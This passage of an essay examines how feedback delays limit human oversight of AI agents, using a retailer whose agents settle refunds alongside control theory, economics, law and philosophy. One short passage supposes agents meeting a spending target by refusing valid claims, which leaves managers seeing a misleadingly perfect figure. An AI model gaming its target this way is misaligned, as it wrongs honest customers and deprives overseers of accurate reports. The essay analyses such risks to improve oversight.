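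Daily figures would remove this illusion. But if the managers can still change the policy only every 90 days, they will see the cycle but be unable to counter it. Two measurements per cycle is the minimum, and engineers usually take many more.

The drones had a similar problem on a smaller scale. One of them ran its control software 1,000 times a second, but readings of its position arrived by wifi only 100 to 200 times a second and occasionally dropped out. Between readings, the software used the last one as if it were current, so its estimate of the drone's state could be wrong.

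The managers don't need feedback to prepare for changes with a known date, such as a new consumer law. They can also write a longer return period into the policy in November, before people start returning unwanted presents.

### Slow managers above fast agents

These limits don't require people to act as fast as everything they control. Engineers routinely put a slow outer loop above a fast inner one, a design known as cascade control. In a heating system, for example, the outer loop might set a target temperature for the radiators based on the room's temperature, while the inner loop adjusts a valve to keep them at that target. If the boiler suddenly runs hot, the inner loop closes the valve before the room has warmed noticeably, so the outer loop doesn't need to respond.

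Leong and Doyle suggest a simple way to see the effect of delay in human vision. A person who shakes her head while looking at her own hand sees the hand fairly clearly, but if she keeps her head still and shakes the hand equally fast, it blurs. The same muscles move her eyes in both cases. When her head moves, a fast reflex keeps her gaze steady, but following a moving hand depends on vision, which is much slower.

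A robot's central computer has the information needed to coordinate the whole robot, but its messages take time to reach the motors. Small processors next to the motors are fast but have information only about their own wheel or joint. Designers therefore have to choose which part of the control to make fast. In *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers*, Zhao, Paine and colleagues (2015) split a robot's controller into stiffness, which pulls the robot towards the intended position, and damping, which resists its motion so that it doesn't overshoot.

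Zhao and colleagues found that stability depended much more on the damping delay than on the stiffness delay. In their tests, a single motor quickly went out of control at high settings when damping was 15 milliseconds late, but it tolerated the same delay in stiffness. In another test, the motor moved an arm with an extra 4.5 kg weight that the controller had not allowed for. Raising the stiffness delay from 2 to 20 milliseconds increased the position error by about a third and the speed error by about two thirds.

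They then tried the design on a wheeled robot whose central computer worked with a delay of 22 milliseconds, 15 of which they had added on purpose. When the computer handled both stiffness and damping, the robot began to shake unless the stiffness was low. They then kept the central delay the same but moved damping to the processors at the wheels, which updated every half a millisecond. This let them raise the stiffness by a factor of 4.7, and the robot's position error on a circular course fell by 62–65%.

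This is good evidence that a slow controller can keep a fast system stable without handing over every decision. It is less clear how to copy the design in an organisation. Zhao and colleagues had equations for the motors, so they could work out which task was sensitive to delay. Managers usually have to judge this from experience, and may find out about a sensitive task only when it goes wrong.

The retailer's agents already act as an inner loop for some disturbances. If a lorry crashes and 2,000 kettles arrive broken, the agents pay more kettle refunds that day and nobody has to revise the policy. The managers can spend the review on slower questions, such as whether customers still need 60 days to report a fault. But if fraudsters learn to fake photographs, agents that only check for a photograph will approve the false claims quickly and correctly under the policy. The inner loop does not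 correct for that change, so the managers have to handle it through their slower loop.

A good inner loop can also hide trouble from the outer one. As van Beers and colleagues point out, a controller that keeps a deteriorating system on target can leave the damage unnoticed until control suddenly fails. For instance, the agents might offset rising fraud by questioning honest customers more closely, and so keep refund spending at exactly 10%. The managers would see no reason to act unless they also knew how hard the agents were working to hit the target.

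### What Ashby's law is about

People often cite the law of requisite variety when they discuss whether humans can control complex systems. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where he used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities. A regulator faces a variety of disturbances and uses a variety of responses to try to keep the variety of outcomes small.

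Suppose the retailer receives twelve kinds of complaint, and the agents can pay, refuse or ask for a photograph. Suppose also, as Ashby does in his basic argument, that the same response to different kinds of complaint always leads to different outcomes. Each outcome can then arise from at most three kinds of complaint, one for each response, so the twelve kinds must produce at least four outcomes, however the agents choose. The agents would need at least twelve responses to bring every complaint to the same good outcome.

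Ashby's law therefore concerns the range of responses, not how soon they arrive. It gives a reason to doubt a short policy with few options, but recent papers go beyond the law when they use it to show that people are too slow to control fast machines. Managers with twelve responses could meet Ashby's test and still do badly because they always respond two months late. Picking a response in a millisecond would not help an agent pass the test if it had only three to choose from.

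Ashby's work is relevant to speed because he compared a regulator to a communication channel, which can carry only so much information per unit of time. A committee that settles four questions a year may well lack capacity in this sense. But a channel with high capacity can still have a long delay, as when a van full of paper files takes all day to arrive.

### Where the comparison with engineering fails

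Shulman and Meyer (2019), in *Is Privacy Controllable?*, tried to apply control theory to how people manage the personal information they disclose. They found that the consequences of a disclosure arrive at an uncertain time, and that people may not connect them with what they did. Many feedback loops run at once, and people's preferences change. Shulman and Meyer still consider the theory useful for asking questions about privacy, but caution against translating it one-to-one.

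The retailer has all of these difficulties. When refunds fall in April, the managers may not know whether to credit their February revision, a better supplier or the end of the Christmas returns. They also have no single error signal like the temperature of a room. Refund spending can be on target while the agents pay too many fraudsters and refuse equally costly claims from honest customers. The managers could combine spending, complaints and fraud into one score, but they would have to decide how many complaints should count as much as a thousand dollars of spending, and they might later change their minds.

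Fraudsters adapt to a policy, and even to one they only expect, whereas hot water doesn't respond to the bather's plans. If they think the managers will tighten the rules in April, they may hurry to file their claims in March. The managers can then no longer set the correction rate k by themselves, because the effect of a revision depends on how other people expect them to behave.

AI agents can react to their controller too. If the agents are told to meet the 10% target, they might do so by refusing valid claims whenever spending is high. The managers would then see an error of zero at every review, and a shorter delay would only give them the same misleading figure sooner.

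## Why policies and laws are revised slowly, and when that is right

In an organisation, the delay that the shower equation treats as a single number consists of several steps that different people carry out. Managers who want to shorten the delay need to know which step takes the most time. They also need to know how much of the delay to keep, because customers, citizens and companies plan around rules and lose something whenever the rules change. Economists have studied these steps longest, because governments that try to smooth out booms and recessions rely on old figures and slow procedures.

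### From noticing to taking effect

Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the lag in economic policy into the time before anyone recognises a need for action, the time before the government acts, and the time before the action takes effect. The second part divides into deciding on a measure and putting it into force, which makes four stages.

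A government's two main tools for managing the economy are slow at different stages. Changes to taxes and public spending usually need a vote in the legislature. President Johnson proposed an income-tax surcharge in January 1967 to restrain inflation, and signed it into law in June 1968. Supporters of active policy had earlier failed to win the president a standing power to make quick, temporary tax changes. Once a tax law passes, however, take-home pay changes within weeks. A central bank's committee, by contrast, can change interest rates in a day, but firms and households may take a year or more to adjust their borrowing and spending.

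At the retailer, noticing a problem with a policy takes 45 days on average and up to 90, and deciding on a revision and putting it into force take another 14. These stages make up the revision lag. The revision then has to take effect, and agents shorten part of that stage. Three hundred clerks would need training in a new policy, and some would apply the old one from habit for weeks, whereas agents can apply the new text to the next request. But customers adjust more slowly. Fraudsters may keep sending faked photographs for a month after the photographs stop working, and honest customers will still expect the old terms.

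### When corrections add to the swings

In 1953 Friedman worked out how good a government's timing has to be before its corrections help at all. The argument in Friedman's *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* needs only the formula for the variance of a sum. Let X be the amount by which refund spending would differ from its average if the managers did nothing, and let Y be the effect of all their corrections. Spending then differs from its average by X + Y, and the variance of that (the average squared size of the swings) is

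σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

Here σX and σY are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of X and Y, and ρ is the correlation between them, which runs from −1 for corrections that always push exactly the right way to +1 for corrections that always push the wrong way. The corrections reduce the variance only if the total is below σX², which means

ρ < −σY / (2σX)

Suppose that σX is 10 and σY is 5. Without corrections the variance is 100, and perfectly timed corrections reduce it to 25. Corrections reduce the variance only if their correlation with the disturbance is below −0.25. If a lag weakens the correlation to −0.2, the variance is 105, and the managers would have done better to leave the policy alone, even though their corrections still push in the right direction more often than not. Corrections unrelated to the disturbance raise the variance to 125, because they add their own.

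If we also assume that disturbances fade gradually, this gives a limit on the lag. Suppose disturbances one month apart have a correlation of 0.8, those two months apart 0.64, and so on. The managers offset either half or all of each disturbance, but their correction arrives some months late.

| Correction arrives | Variance if managers offset half | Variance if managers offset all |
|---|---|---|
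| At once | 25 | 0 |
| 1 month late | 45 | 40 |
| 3 months late | 74 | 98 |
| 4 months late | 84 | 118 |
| 7 months late | 104 | 158 |

Managers who try to offset everything do harm once the delay reaches four months, while those who offset half do no harm until it reaches seven. As with the shower, corrections should be gentler when the delay is longer. At a correlation of −0.2, the best typical size for corrections is 2 instead of 5, and even corrections of that size only reduce the variance from 100 to 96.

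Economists don't dispute the formula, but they disagree about how strong the correlation is in practice. Friedman thought it weak because the lags in monetary policy are variable as well as long. If a change in interest rates always took nine months to work, a central bank could aim nine months ahead, but it can't aim well if the effect sometimes takes four months and sometimes eighteen. Defenders of active policy hoped that better forecasts would solve this. The textbook chapter *Alternative Perspectives on Stabilization Policy* opens with Friedman's comparison of monetary policy to a passenger who occasionally leans over from the back seat and jerks the steering wheel, and whom he wanted to restrain more than he wanted a skilled driver.

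This kind of harm differs from the growing swings in the shower example. Peston (1972), in *Correlation Between Targets and Instruments*, points out that economists used "destabilizing policy" to mean both policy that increases the variance and policy that makes a stable system unstable. Suppose that 80% of any excess in refund spending carries over to the next month. If the managers subtract 170% of last month's excess, an excess of 10 becomes a shortfall of 9, then an excess of about 8. The swings die away, but new disturbances keep starting more, and the variance is almost twice what it would be with no correction. If the managers subtract 200%, an excess of 10 becomes a shortfall of 12, and the swings grow without limit. A company may notice growing swings quickly, but it could attribute the milder harm to the market for years.

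Friedman's 1948 paper proposed fixed rules instead. Tax rates and benefit rules would stay the same in good years and bad, and the government would create money to cover deficits and withdraw it when there was a surplus. In a recession, people pay less tax because they earn less, and more of them claim benefits. This supports spending without anyone having to notice the recession or vote on a response. Friedman had designed the framework for long-run aims and found that it also tended to offset the business cycle. A policy can therefore stay unchanged for years and still respond quickly, as the refund agents do when a lorry-load of kettles arrives broken. But it can do so only for the kinds of change its drafters allowed for, either by setting a rate that works automatically or by authorising a change in advance.

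### Whether law lags behind technology

Lawmakers are the standard example of slow revision. The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that inventions and other material conditions usually change first, and that laws, customs and institutions adapt later. He called this delay cultural lag. For example, factory machinery made accidents at work common in the late nineteenth century, but most American states passed workers' compensation laws only after 1910. Until then, an injured worker often had to sue his employer under rules that dated from a time of small workshops.

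David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explained why acting sooner has drawbacks. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, careers and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. A lawmaker who shortens the noticing stage by acting on early signs will sometimes regulate the wrong thing. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken.

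The lawyer Gary Marchant, who edited a 2011 book on what he and his colleagues call the pacing problem, argues that the gap between technology and law is growing because technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are slowing down. The US Congress, for instance, first received a bill against genetic discrimination in 1995 but did not pass one until 2008.

Lyria Bennett Moses, another legal scholar, doubts that "law lags behind technology" is usually the right diagnosis. Most law applies to new technology without any change. Somebody who fakes a photograph of a broken vase with an image generator commits fraud just as surely as somebody who breaks the vase with a hammer. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates four problems that the slogan runs together, and each can arise under the refund policy:

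- New conduct may need a rule of its own, as when customers' software starts filing claims for every $6 mug.
- It may be unclear how an old rule applies. If a courier leaves a parcel in a locker, the 60 days could run from the day it arrived there or from the day the customer collected it.
- An old rule may now cover too much or too little, as the $50 threshold for photographs would after a few years of inflation.
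- The reason for a rule may have disappeared. Asking for a photograph achieves little once anyone can fake one.

Speed matters differently for each problem. One member of staff can rule on the locker in an afternoon, without a new policy, but because photographs are useless, claims have to be checked in a different way. Bennett Moses's list is compatible with Marchant's view, since some problems on it do need legislation, which has often been slow. But a long gap between an invention and a statute is poor evidence of failure by itself, because the existing law may have been adequate throughout.

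### Different speeds at different levels

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents for decades, connected these delays to control theory. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes safety as the joint work of several levels, from legislators through regulators, company managers and work planners to the staff who run a dangerous process. Each level interprets the rules from above and adds detail about local conditions. Top-down instructions may work well in a stable society, but technology at the operating level now changes much faster than management does, and legislation and regulation change more slowly still.

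People at different levels therefore understand the same process differently. In the tanker and ferry accidents Rasmussen discusses, shipyards relied on established practice while ship designs were changing quickly, and owners and the societies that certify ships did not keep legislators properly informed. Captains had to learn new ships by sailing them. Rasmussen cites Michael Baram's estimate that US regulators typically need 6–10 years to develop adequate detailed rules. He connects this delay to American employers' "general duty" to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, which leaves the details to people who know the workplace.

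Rasmussen's work also helps to explain how organisations keep working when their rules are revised slowly. Staff rarely follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every local circumstance or every other task staff would have to do at the same time. Civil servants can strike by following every rule. Even in nuclear power stations, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, often for sensible reasons. By the time a formal revision arrives, staff have already made much of the correction informally.

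The same freedom can be dangerous. Rasmussen argues that people under pressure to save money and effort gradually move towards the limit of safe practice. If there are several safeguards, weakening one has no visible effect, so nobody notices until an ordinary slip causes a disaster. His evidence is accident reports and field studies rather than measurements of how fast each level changes, and accident reports over-represent the organisations in which informal changes went wrong. Still, the retailer that replaces its clerks with agents should expect to lose some of the informal corrections the clerks made to its policy. If the agents apply the text strictly, its faults will have full effect until the next review, and if they depart from it as the clerks did, the managers need some way of finding out.

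### A law that arrived before its standards

Much of the delay in the European Union's rules for high-risk AI came after the law was passed. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and was to impose duties from 2 August 2026 on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies expected to use technical standards to work out how to comply, but the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. The European Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

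According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original deadline. The duties for recruitment software will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021, which is within the range that Rasmussen gives for American rules.

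Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer cited in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thinks the delay was inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. A drawback is that systems already on the market before the new dates generally don't have to comply unless their providers change them substantially, though those for public authorities must eventually comply (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay outside the rules indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, sees an incentive for providers to release the riskiest systems early, since those would otherwise carry the most duties.

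The exemption lasts as long as the design stays the same. This is a reasonable way to protect companies that followed the law of the time, but a system's risk can change even if its design doesn't. For example, the hospital models that Kopanitsa followed became less accurate even though nobody had altered them.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the opposite position. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has postponed them without fixing them. She and Lagodinsky would presumably want different laws, but both give reasons to doubt that a delay alone solves much. The delay also doesn't cover the whole Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The amendment that delays the high-risk rules also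 adds a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, in response to apps that had spread since lawmakers adopted the Act. The EU could therefore add a rule within two years when the harm was plain and the remedy was a ban, while duties that needed new standards and new offices took much longer.

### Why people benefit from policies that stay put

Bratman's account of intentions gives a reason to want some slowness in revising policies, because a policy saves deliberation and lets people coordinate only if its owner rarely reopens it. Richard Holton adds that the later judgement may be worse than the earlier one. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he discusses resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. A man resolves in the evening to go running at six. When the alarm rings, he wants to stay in bed, and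 if he thinks the matter over, he is likely to conclude that staying in bed is better, because temptation affects his judgement as well as his desires. Holton argues that it can be rational for him not to reconsider at all, and that weakness of will consists in revising resolutions too readily.

Managers are in the same position if they decide in October to keep checking expensive claims throughout the Christmas season. In December, with long queues and angry messages, the checks will look excessive. The managers expected this pressure when they made the decision, so it gives them no new reason to change course. News that a whole batch of kettles is dangerous would be a reason. The two are hard to tell apart under pressure, since a sales director who dislikes the checks will describe his complaint as new information. A fixed review date helps because the managers then consider the question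 after the pressure has passed, but it delays their response if the sales director turns out to be right.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the power to revise a policy can be harmful even when nobody's judgement is at fault. In their example, it would be best for no one to build on a flood plain. If people are certain that the government will never pay for flood defences, they build elsewhere. But if they know that the government is free to decide later, they expect it to protect any houses that exist by then, because that would be the best choice at that point. So they build, and the government builds the defences. The government makes the best decision at each stage, but the result is worse than if it had been bound from the start not to pay for them.

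The retailer's 60-day return period works the same way. Suppose customers will pay $2 more per order because of it, and honouring it costs the retailer $1.20, leaving a gain of 80 cents. Once customers have paid, the retailer could save most of the $1.20 by cutting the period to 14 days. But if customers expect that, they won't pay the extra $2. A retailer that can rewrite its terms overnight may therefore earn less than one that can't. This argument supports keeping promises that people have already relied on, while leaving the retailer free to offer new terms for new orders. The EU's exemption for existing systems follows similar reasoning, and Caroli's example shows a drawback of this approach.

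Lon Fuller's argument for stable laws in *The Morality of Law* (1964) applies even to rules that nobody has spent money relying on. Fuller imagines a king, Rex, who sincerely wants to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. One is changing the laws so often that his subjects can't guide their conduct by them. For Fuller, a ruler who does this often enough has failed to make law at all, however good each version may be. He accepts that constancy is a matter of degree and has to be balanced against other aims.

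Fuller's concern is for the people who have to live under a rule, so it applies more to some parts of the refund policy than to others. Customers plan around the 60-day limit, but not around the pixel pattern that agents use to recognise a faked photograph. If the managers changed that test every morning, only fraudsters would object. The agents don't need the rules to stay the same, since they can follow a new text as easily as the old one. Replacing clerks with agents removes one reason for slow revision, the need to retrain staff, but leaves the customers' reason as strong as before.

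Regulators of electricity and water companies have used delay deliberately. If a regulator adjusted a monopoly's prices to its costs every month, the company would gain nothing by becoming more efficient, because each saving would immediately lower its prices. If the regulator instead fixes prices for five years, the company keeps whatever it saves until the next review, when the regulator lowers prices and customers begin to benefit. If new pumps cost $30 million and save $10 million a year, the company profits from buying them in the first year of the period but not in the fourth, when it would recover at most $20 million before the review.

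Longer intervals strengthen this incentive, but they also make the fixed price more likely to be wrong. The British energy regulator Ofgem set price controls for eight years from 2013, then returned to five years for the next round, partly because costs so far ahead were hard to predict. A company can also raise its profits by neglecting maintenance, so regulators set service standards too. The argument applies to AI operations only where somebody keeps the savings, such as a contractor who runs the refund agents for a fixed annual fee.

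### Bold and cautious agents

These arguments show that revision can be too frequent as well as too rare, but not how often it should happen. Researchers in artificial intelligence tried to measure this, using Bratman's account of intention to guide the design of software agents. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world in which a robot pushes tiles into holes on a grid that changes unpredictably. The experimenter can vary how fast the world changes and how the robot reasons. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way of reasoning would depend largely on the environment.

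Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simpler version without tiles. The agent scored points by reaching holes, which appeared at random and vanished after a while, so a plan could become pointless before the agent finished it. They measured the agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and made planning take time, so the world kept changing while the agent planned.

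The main comparison was between "bold" agents, which carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, and "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby, while bold agents kept walking toward holes that were gone.

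Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plan until a particular event, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These agents could do better than purely bold ones because they avoided most unnecessary planning but still dropped hopeless plans. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it changes the decision, so an easily checked sign that it will is more valuable than a good timetable. The retailer might review crockery claims when their share of requests jumps, without waiting for day 90.

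The experiments are simple, and the agents had perfect information about the grid, whereas managers who rely on a monthly fraud report would often miss the equivalent of a vanished hole. However, the retailer can review more often than the experiments suggest, because its refund agents keep settling 50,000 requests a day while the managers meet. An agent in the experiments couldn't collect points while it planned. A review still takes staff time, may introduce mistakes and loses the retailer some of its customers' trust.

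### How often to revise

A simple calculation combines the change rate with the cost of deliberating. Suppose that each review costs c, that changes arrive at a rate of λ per day, and that each uncorrected change costs h per day. With a review every T days, a change waits T/2 days on average for the next one. Reviews then cost c/T per day and waiting costs hλT/2 per day. The total is lowest when

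T = √(2c / (λh))

The time a new policy needs to take effect adds to the total cost but does not change the best interval between reviews. Unlike the share of time that a policy fits, the best interval depends on the action rate, because more decisions per day raise h in proportion. If a problem the size of the retailer's $40,000-a-day fraud arises once a month and a review costs $20,000, the best interval is about five and a half days. For the shop with 500 requests a day, the same fraud costs $400 a day and the best interval is about 55 days. A hundredfold increase in the action rate justifies reviewing ten times as often, even if conditions change no faster.

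The square root also means that when conditions change four times as fast, the managers should review only twice as often. The value of c differs between rules. For the test that detects faked photographs, it covers little more than staff time. For the 60-day limit, it also includes confusion among customers who bought under other terms and doubts among prospective customers, so the managers should revise the limit far less often. The formula assumes that an uncorrected change costs the same every day. Fraud that doubles every week costs more each day it goes uncorrected, so the managers would have to review sooner than the formula suggests.

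## Whether a policy written for past conditions still directs present action

Even if the managers review the refund policy at the cheapest interval, the agents spend part of the time applying rules that no longer suit the conditions. The retailer loses money during that time, but it is less obvious whether the managers have also stopped directing the work. The argument that they have runs in four steps:

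1. People direct an operation now only if what it does now responds to their reasons.
2. Their reasons reach the agents only through the policy.
3. Once conditions change, the policy prescribes what their reasons no longer support.
4. The periods between such a change and its correction make up most of the operation's life.

If all four are true, people do not direct the operation for most of the time.

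*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) similarly argues that when systems move faster than oversight, "rules written in advance cannot govern outcomes". Rohde heads a foundation that advises companies on AI. In his example, a chief executive sets a strategy and an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews, which leaves her with only nominal authority.

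This argument is too broad, since it would also apply to large retailers, whose chief executives never reviewed their clerks' decisions. Rohde adds that a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an AI system will decide in 2026. But managers who set a 60-day limit on returns only need to anticipate the kinds of case that will come up, not which customers the agents will refuse. The rule fails when a new kind of case appears. Rohde also cites Ashby's law as requiring regulators to be as fast as what they regulate, although the law concerns the range of responses. His later claim that static rules are "necessary but insufficient" is much easier to accept.

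The four-step argument is better because it relies on change instead of speed. One step is that the managers' reasons reach the agents only through the policy. Suppose for now that this is true because the agents apply the policy's text as written and don't work out its purpose for themselves. The other three steps are still open to doubt.

### Steering a rover from Earth

People often control things that respond late, so it may be too strict to require an immediate response. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2020) considered such a case when they examined which reasons a self-driving car should track. They order reasons on a "proximity scale" by how closely each one influences what the system does. When a driver turns right, the most proximal reason is her intention to leave the motorway. Her plan to get home, her wish for an early night and her aim of doing well at work are more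 distal. Traffic laws, which express the reasons of lawmakers, are more distal still.

A car can respond well to a driver's proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake, and badly to distal ones, such as a plan to arrive safely. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, which was partly steering itself, hit a lorry. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it was responsive to his proximal reasons. But it responded badly to his plan to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor pulled over when he ignored its warnings.

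Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then imagine a rover on Mars that somebody on Earth intends to steer away from a crater. The rover responds about 14 minutes later. They hold that this delay leaves the scale unchanged, because the scale depends on how close the reasons are to the action relative to each other. The intention to avoid the crater is still more proximal than the plan to explore the valley.

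That is right about the order of the reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the operator still has a reason to turn when the wheels move. Her picture of the crater was already 14 minutes old when she saw it, so her command reaches the rover at least 28 minutes after the picture was taken. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a drive of 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. At that pace the rover would be about 46 metres further on when the command arrived, and a turn that would have avoided the crater might now take it into a boulder.

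Real operators therefore study the terrain instead, plot a route through waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole plan to the rover. This works partly because Martian rocks don't move, so a picture of a boulder field is nearly as useful tomorrow as today. The retailer's average lag of 59 days would also do no harm if fraud changed as little as that terrain. The rover example shows that a delayed response can still follow somebody's reasons, but it doesn't help managers whose reasons have changed during the delay.

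The example also assumes that every reason arrives equally late. In a company, a new budget target may reach the agents within an hour, while a better test for faked photographs has to wait for the next review. Unequal delays can change the order in which reasons reach the agents, so that a general aim takes effect before the detailed instructions for pursuing it.

### What the managers wanted, want and would want

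Suppose the managers gather evidence on day 0 and keep the rule that a customer who claims more than $50 for broken crockery must send a photograph. On day 20, fraudsters learn to fake the photographs. On day 50, an agent following the rule accepts a fake and pays $60 for a vase that never broke. The managers find out about the fakes at their next review on day 90, and a new policy takes effect on day 104.

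This payment matches the reasons the managers had on day 0, when a photograph was good evidence. It also matches their reasons on day 50, because they don't know about the fakes and would tell the agent to pay if somebody described the claim to them. The payment conflicts only with the reasons they would have if they knew the facts.

If "their reasons" means what the managers actually think, the conflict lasts from day 90 to day 104. If it means what they would think if informed, the conflict begins on day 20. Anyone who uses the four-step argument has to choose one meaning and keep to it.

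Veluwenkamp (2022) gives a reason to prefer the earlier date in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. He distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, on a common view a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

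Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind it do. An addict who cannot stop taking a drug acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. But she lacks control because she cannot act on the facts that count in favour of stopping, such as the better life she would have. Responding to motives, whether one's own or those of a system's users, is therefore not enough for control. The faked photograph is a normative reason not to pay for the vase, even if no manager knows about it.

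On its own, however, this would turn every mistake into a loss of direction. If a manager approved each claim herself and the fake fooled her on day 20, she would have made a mistake but still directed the payment. Fischer and Ravizza's theory avoids this result, because the process behind an action can be responsive enough to reasons and still sometimes go wrong. The manager might notice a week later that she had seen the same cracked vase before, whereas agents that apply a fixed text will pay for it on day 21 and again on day 89. If the managers have lost direction of crockery refunds, it is because nothing in the process can correct the error before day 104, not simply because the agents got a case wrong.

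Veluwenkamp also raises the difficulty that some normative reasons may apply equally to everyone. If a fraud is a reason for anybody not to pay, an operation that refuses fraudulent claims responds to that reason whoever set it up, so we can't infer from its good behaviour whose direction it is under. He thinks the most plausible solution is to use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, instead tie the relevant reasons to people's roles. On their view, the head of refunds has reasons to protect the retailer and its customers because of her post.

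To judge whether a policy still directs present action, it seems best to consider what the managers would want, given their own aims, if they knew the facts. Told about the fakes, one retailer might accept some fraud to spare honest customers trouble, while another might refuse every claim until the customer returned the pieces. Each choice would depend on the facts but still reflect the retailer's own aims. A policy is stale when the managers who wrote it would no longer endorse what it prescribes if they knew the facts. Veluwenkamp notes that some philosophers define normative reasons in a related way, by the motives people would have under ideal conditions.

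### Policies that already provide for a change

A policy can still prescribe the right action after conditions change if it already includes instructions for that change. For example, the managers could write, "If crockery claims exceed 6% of a day's requests, stop accepting photographs and ask customers to return the pieces." When the share reaches 7%, the agents start asking for returns that day, without anyone reviewing or rewriting the policy. Unlike a simple policy, which prescribes one action for each kind of case, a conditional policy lets the action vary with circumstances. Friedman's fixed rules for taxes and benefits handled recessions this way.

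Baum and colleagues develop this idea into a general account of directing agents in advance. Before the agent acts, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when to hand a matter back to a human. They argue that an agent that follows such an agenda tracks the person's distal reasons, which checking its individual actions would not achieve.

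Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it declines a disproportionate number of their requests, which conflicts with her commitment to mentoring. She could have approved every refusal without seeing the pattern. If she had written the commitment into the agenda on Monday, she might have directed the agent better on Thursday than by watching it work.

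This is a serious reply to the four-step argument, but it is limited in cases that nobody foresaw. The entries in an agenda are defaults that further facts can override. For instance, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues accept that a fuller statement of the default could not have covered every such exception in advance. The triggers are meant to help by letting the agent ask a human when it is uncertain or a case looks new. But a good fake looks like an ordinary photograph, so it may not prompt a question. The 6% rule would detect the fraud by its volume, but fraudsters who spread their claims across crockery, lamps and kettles might avoid both safeguards.

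Baum and colleagues also require revisions to reach the agent on a timescale that matches the inspections, and they count it as a failure if the next inspection examines behaviour from before the last revision took effect. At the retailer, 14 of the 90 days under review fall before that point. If the managers reviewed the policy every week and revisions still took 14 days to take effect, all the behaviour they examined would fall before it.

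A conditional policy therefore still goes stale, but only through changes that nobody provided for. The difference can be large. Suppose conditions change at random, once a month on average, and the managers have provided for three quarters of the changes. The remaining changes then arrive every four months on average, and under the staleness model the policy fits 63% of the time, compared with 20% if they had provided for none.

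### How much change the argument needs

On the retailer's present timetable, the policy is out of date more than half the time only if unforeseen changes arrive more often than about once every 79 days. If the managers review it every 30 days and need one day to put a revision into force, changes would have to arrive more often than about once every three weeks for the policy to be out of date that much. Rules about fraud or rivals' prices could well change that fast, but the 60-day return period almost certainly doesn't.

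A policy that is out of date most of the time may still give the right answer in most cases. If one change a month makes the policy wrong for a different 2% of refunds, and each correction takes an average of 59 days, about two changes await correction at any moment and about 4% of refunds are wrong. For most refunds to be wrong, more than 25 such changes would have to be awaiting correction at once, which would take about three new changes a week at the same average lag.

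Counting wrong refunds understates the problem, however, because tracking also depends on what the agents would have done if the facts had been different. On day 50 an honest customer receives $60 for a vase that really did break, as the managers would want. But the agent would also have paid her if she had faked the photograph. It is right about her in the same way the image classifier was right about wolves in snow. If 7% of requests are crockery claims and 2% are frauds, the agents handle all 7% with a test that no longer works. Two changes of this size affect about 14% of refunds. By this measure, a new change every eight days would be enough to affect most refunds.

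| What to count at the retailer, with one unforeseen change a month | Share |
|---|---|
| Time when at least one change awaits correction | 80% |
| Time when the managers know about such a change | 15% |
| Refunds that the agents decide wrongly | 4% |
| Refunds that the agents decide with a test that no longer works | 14% |

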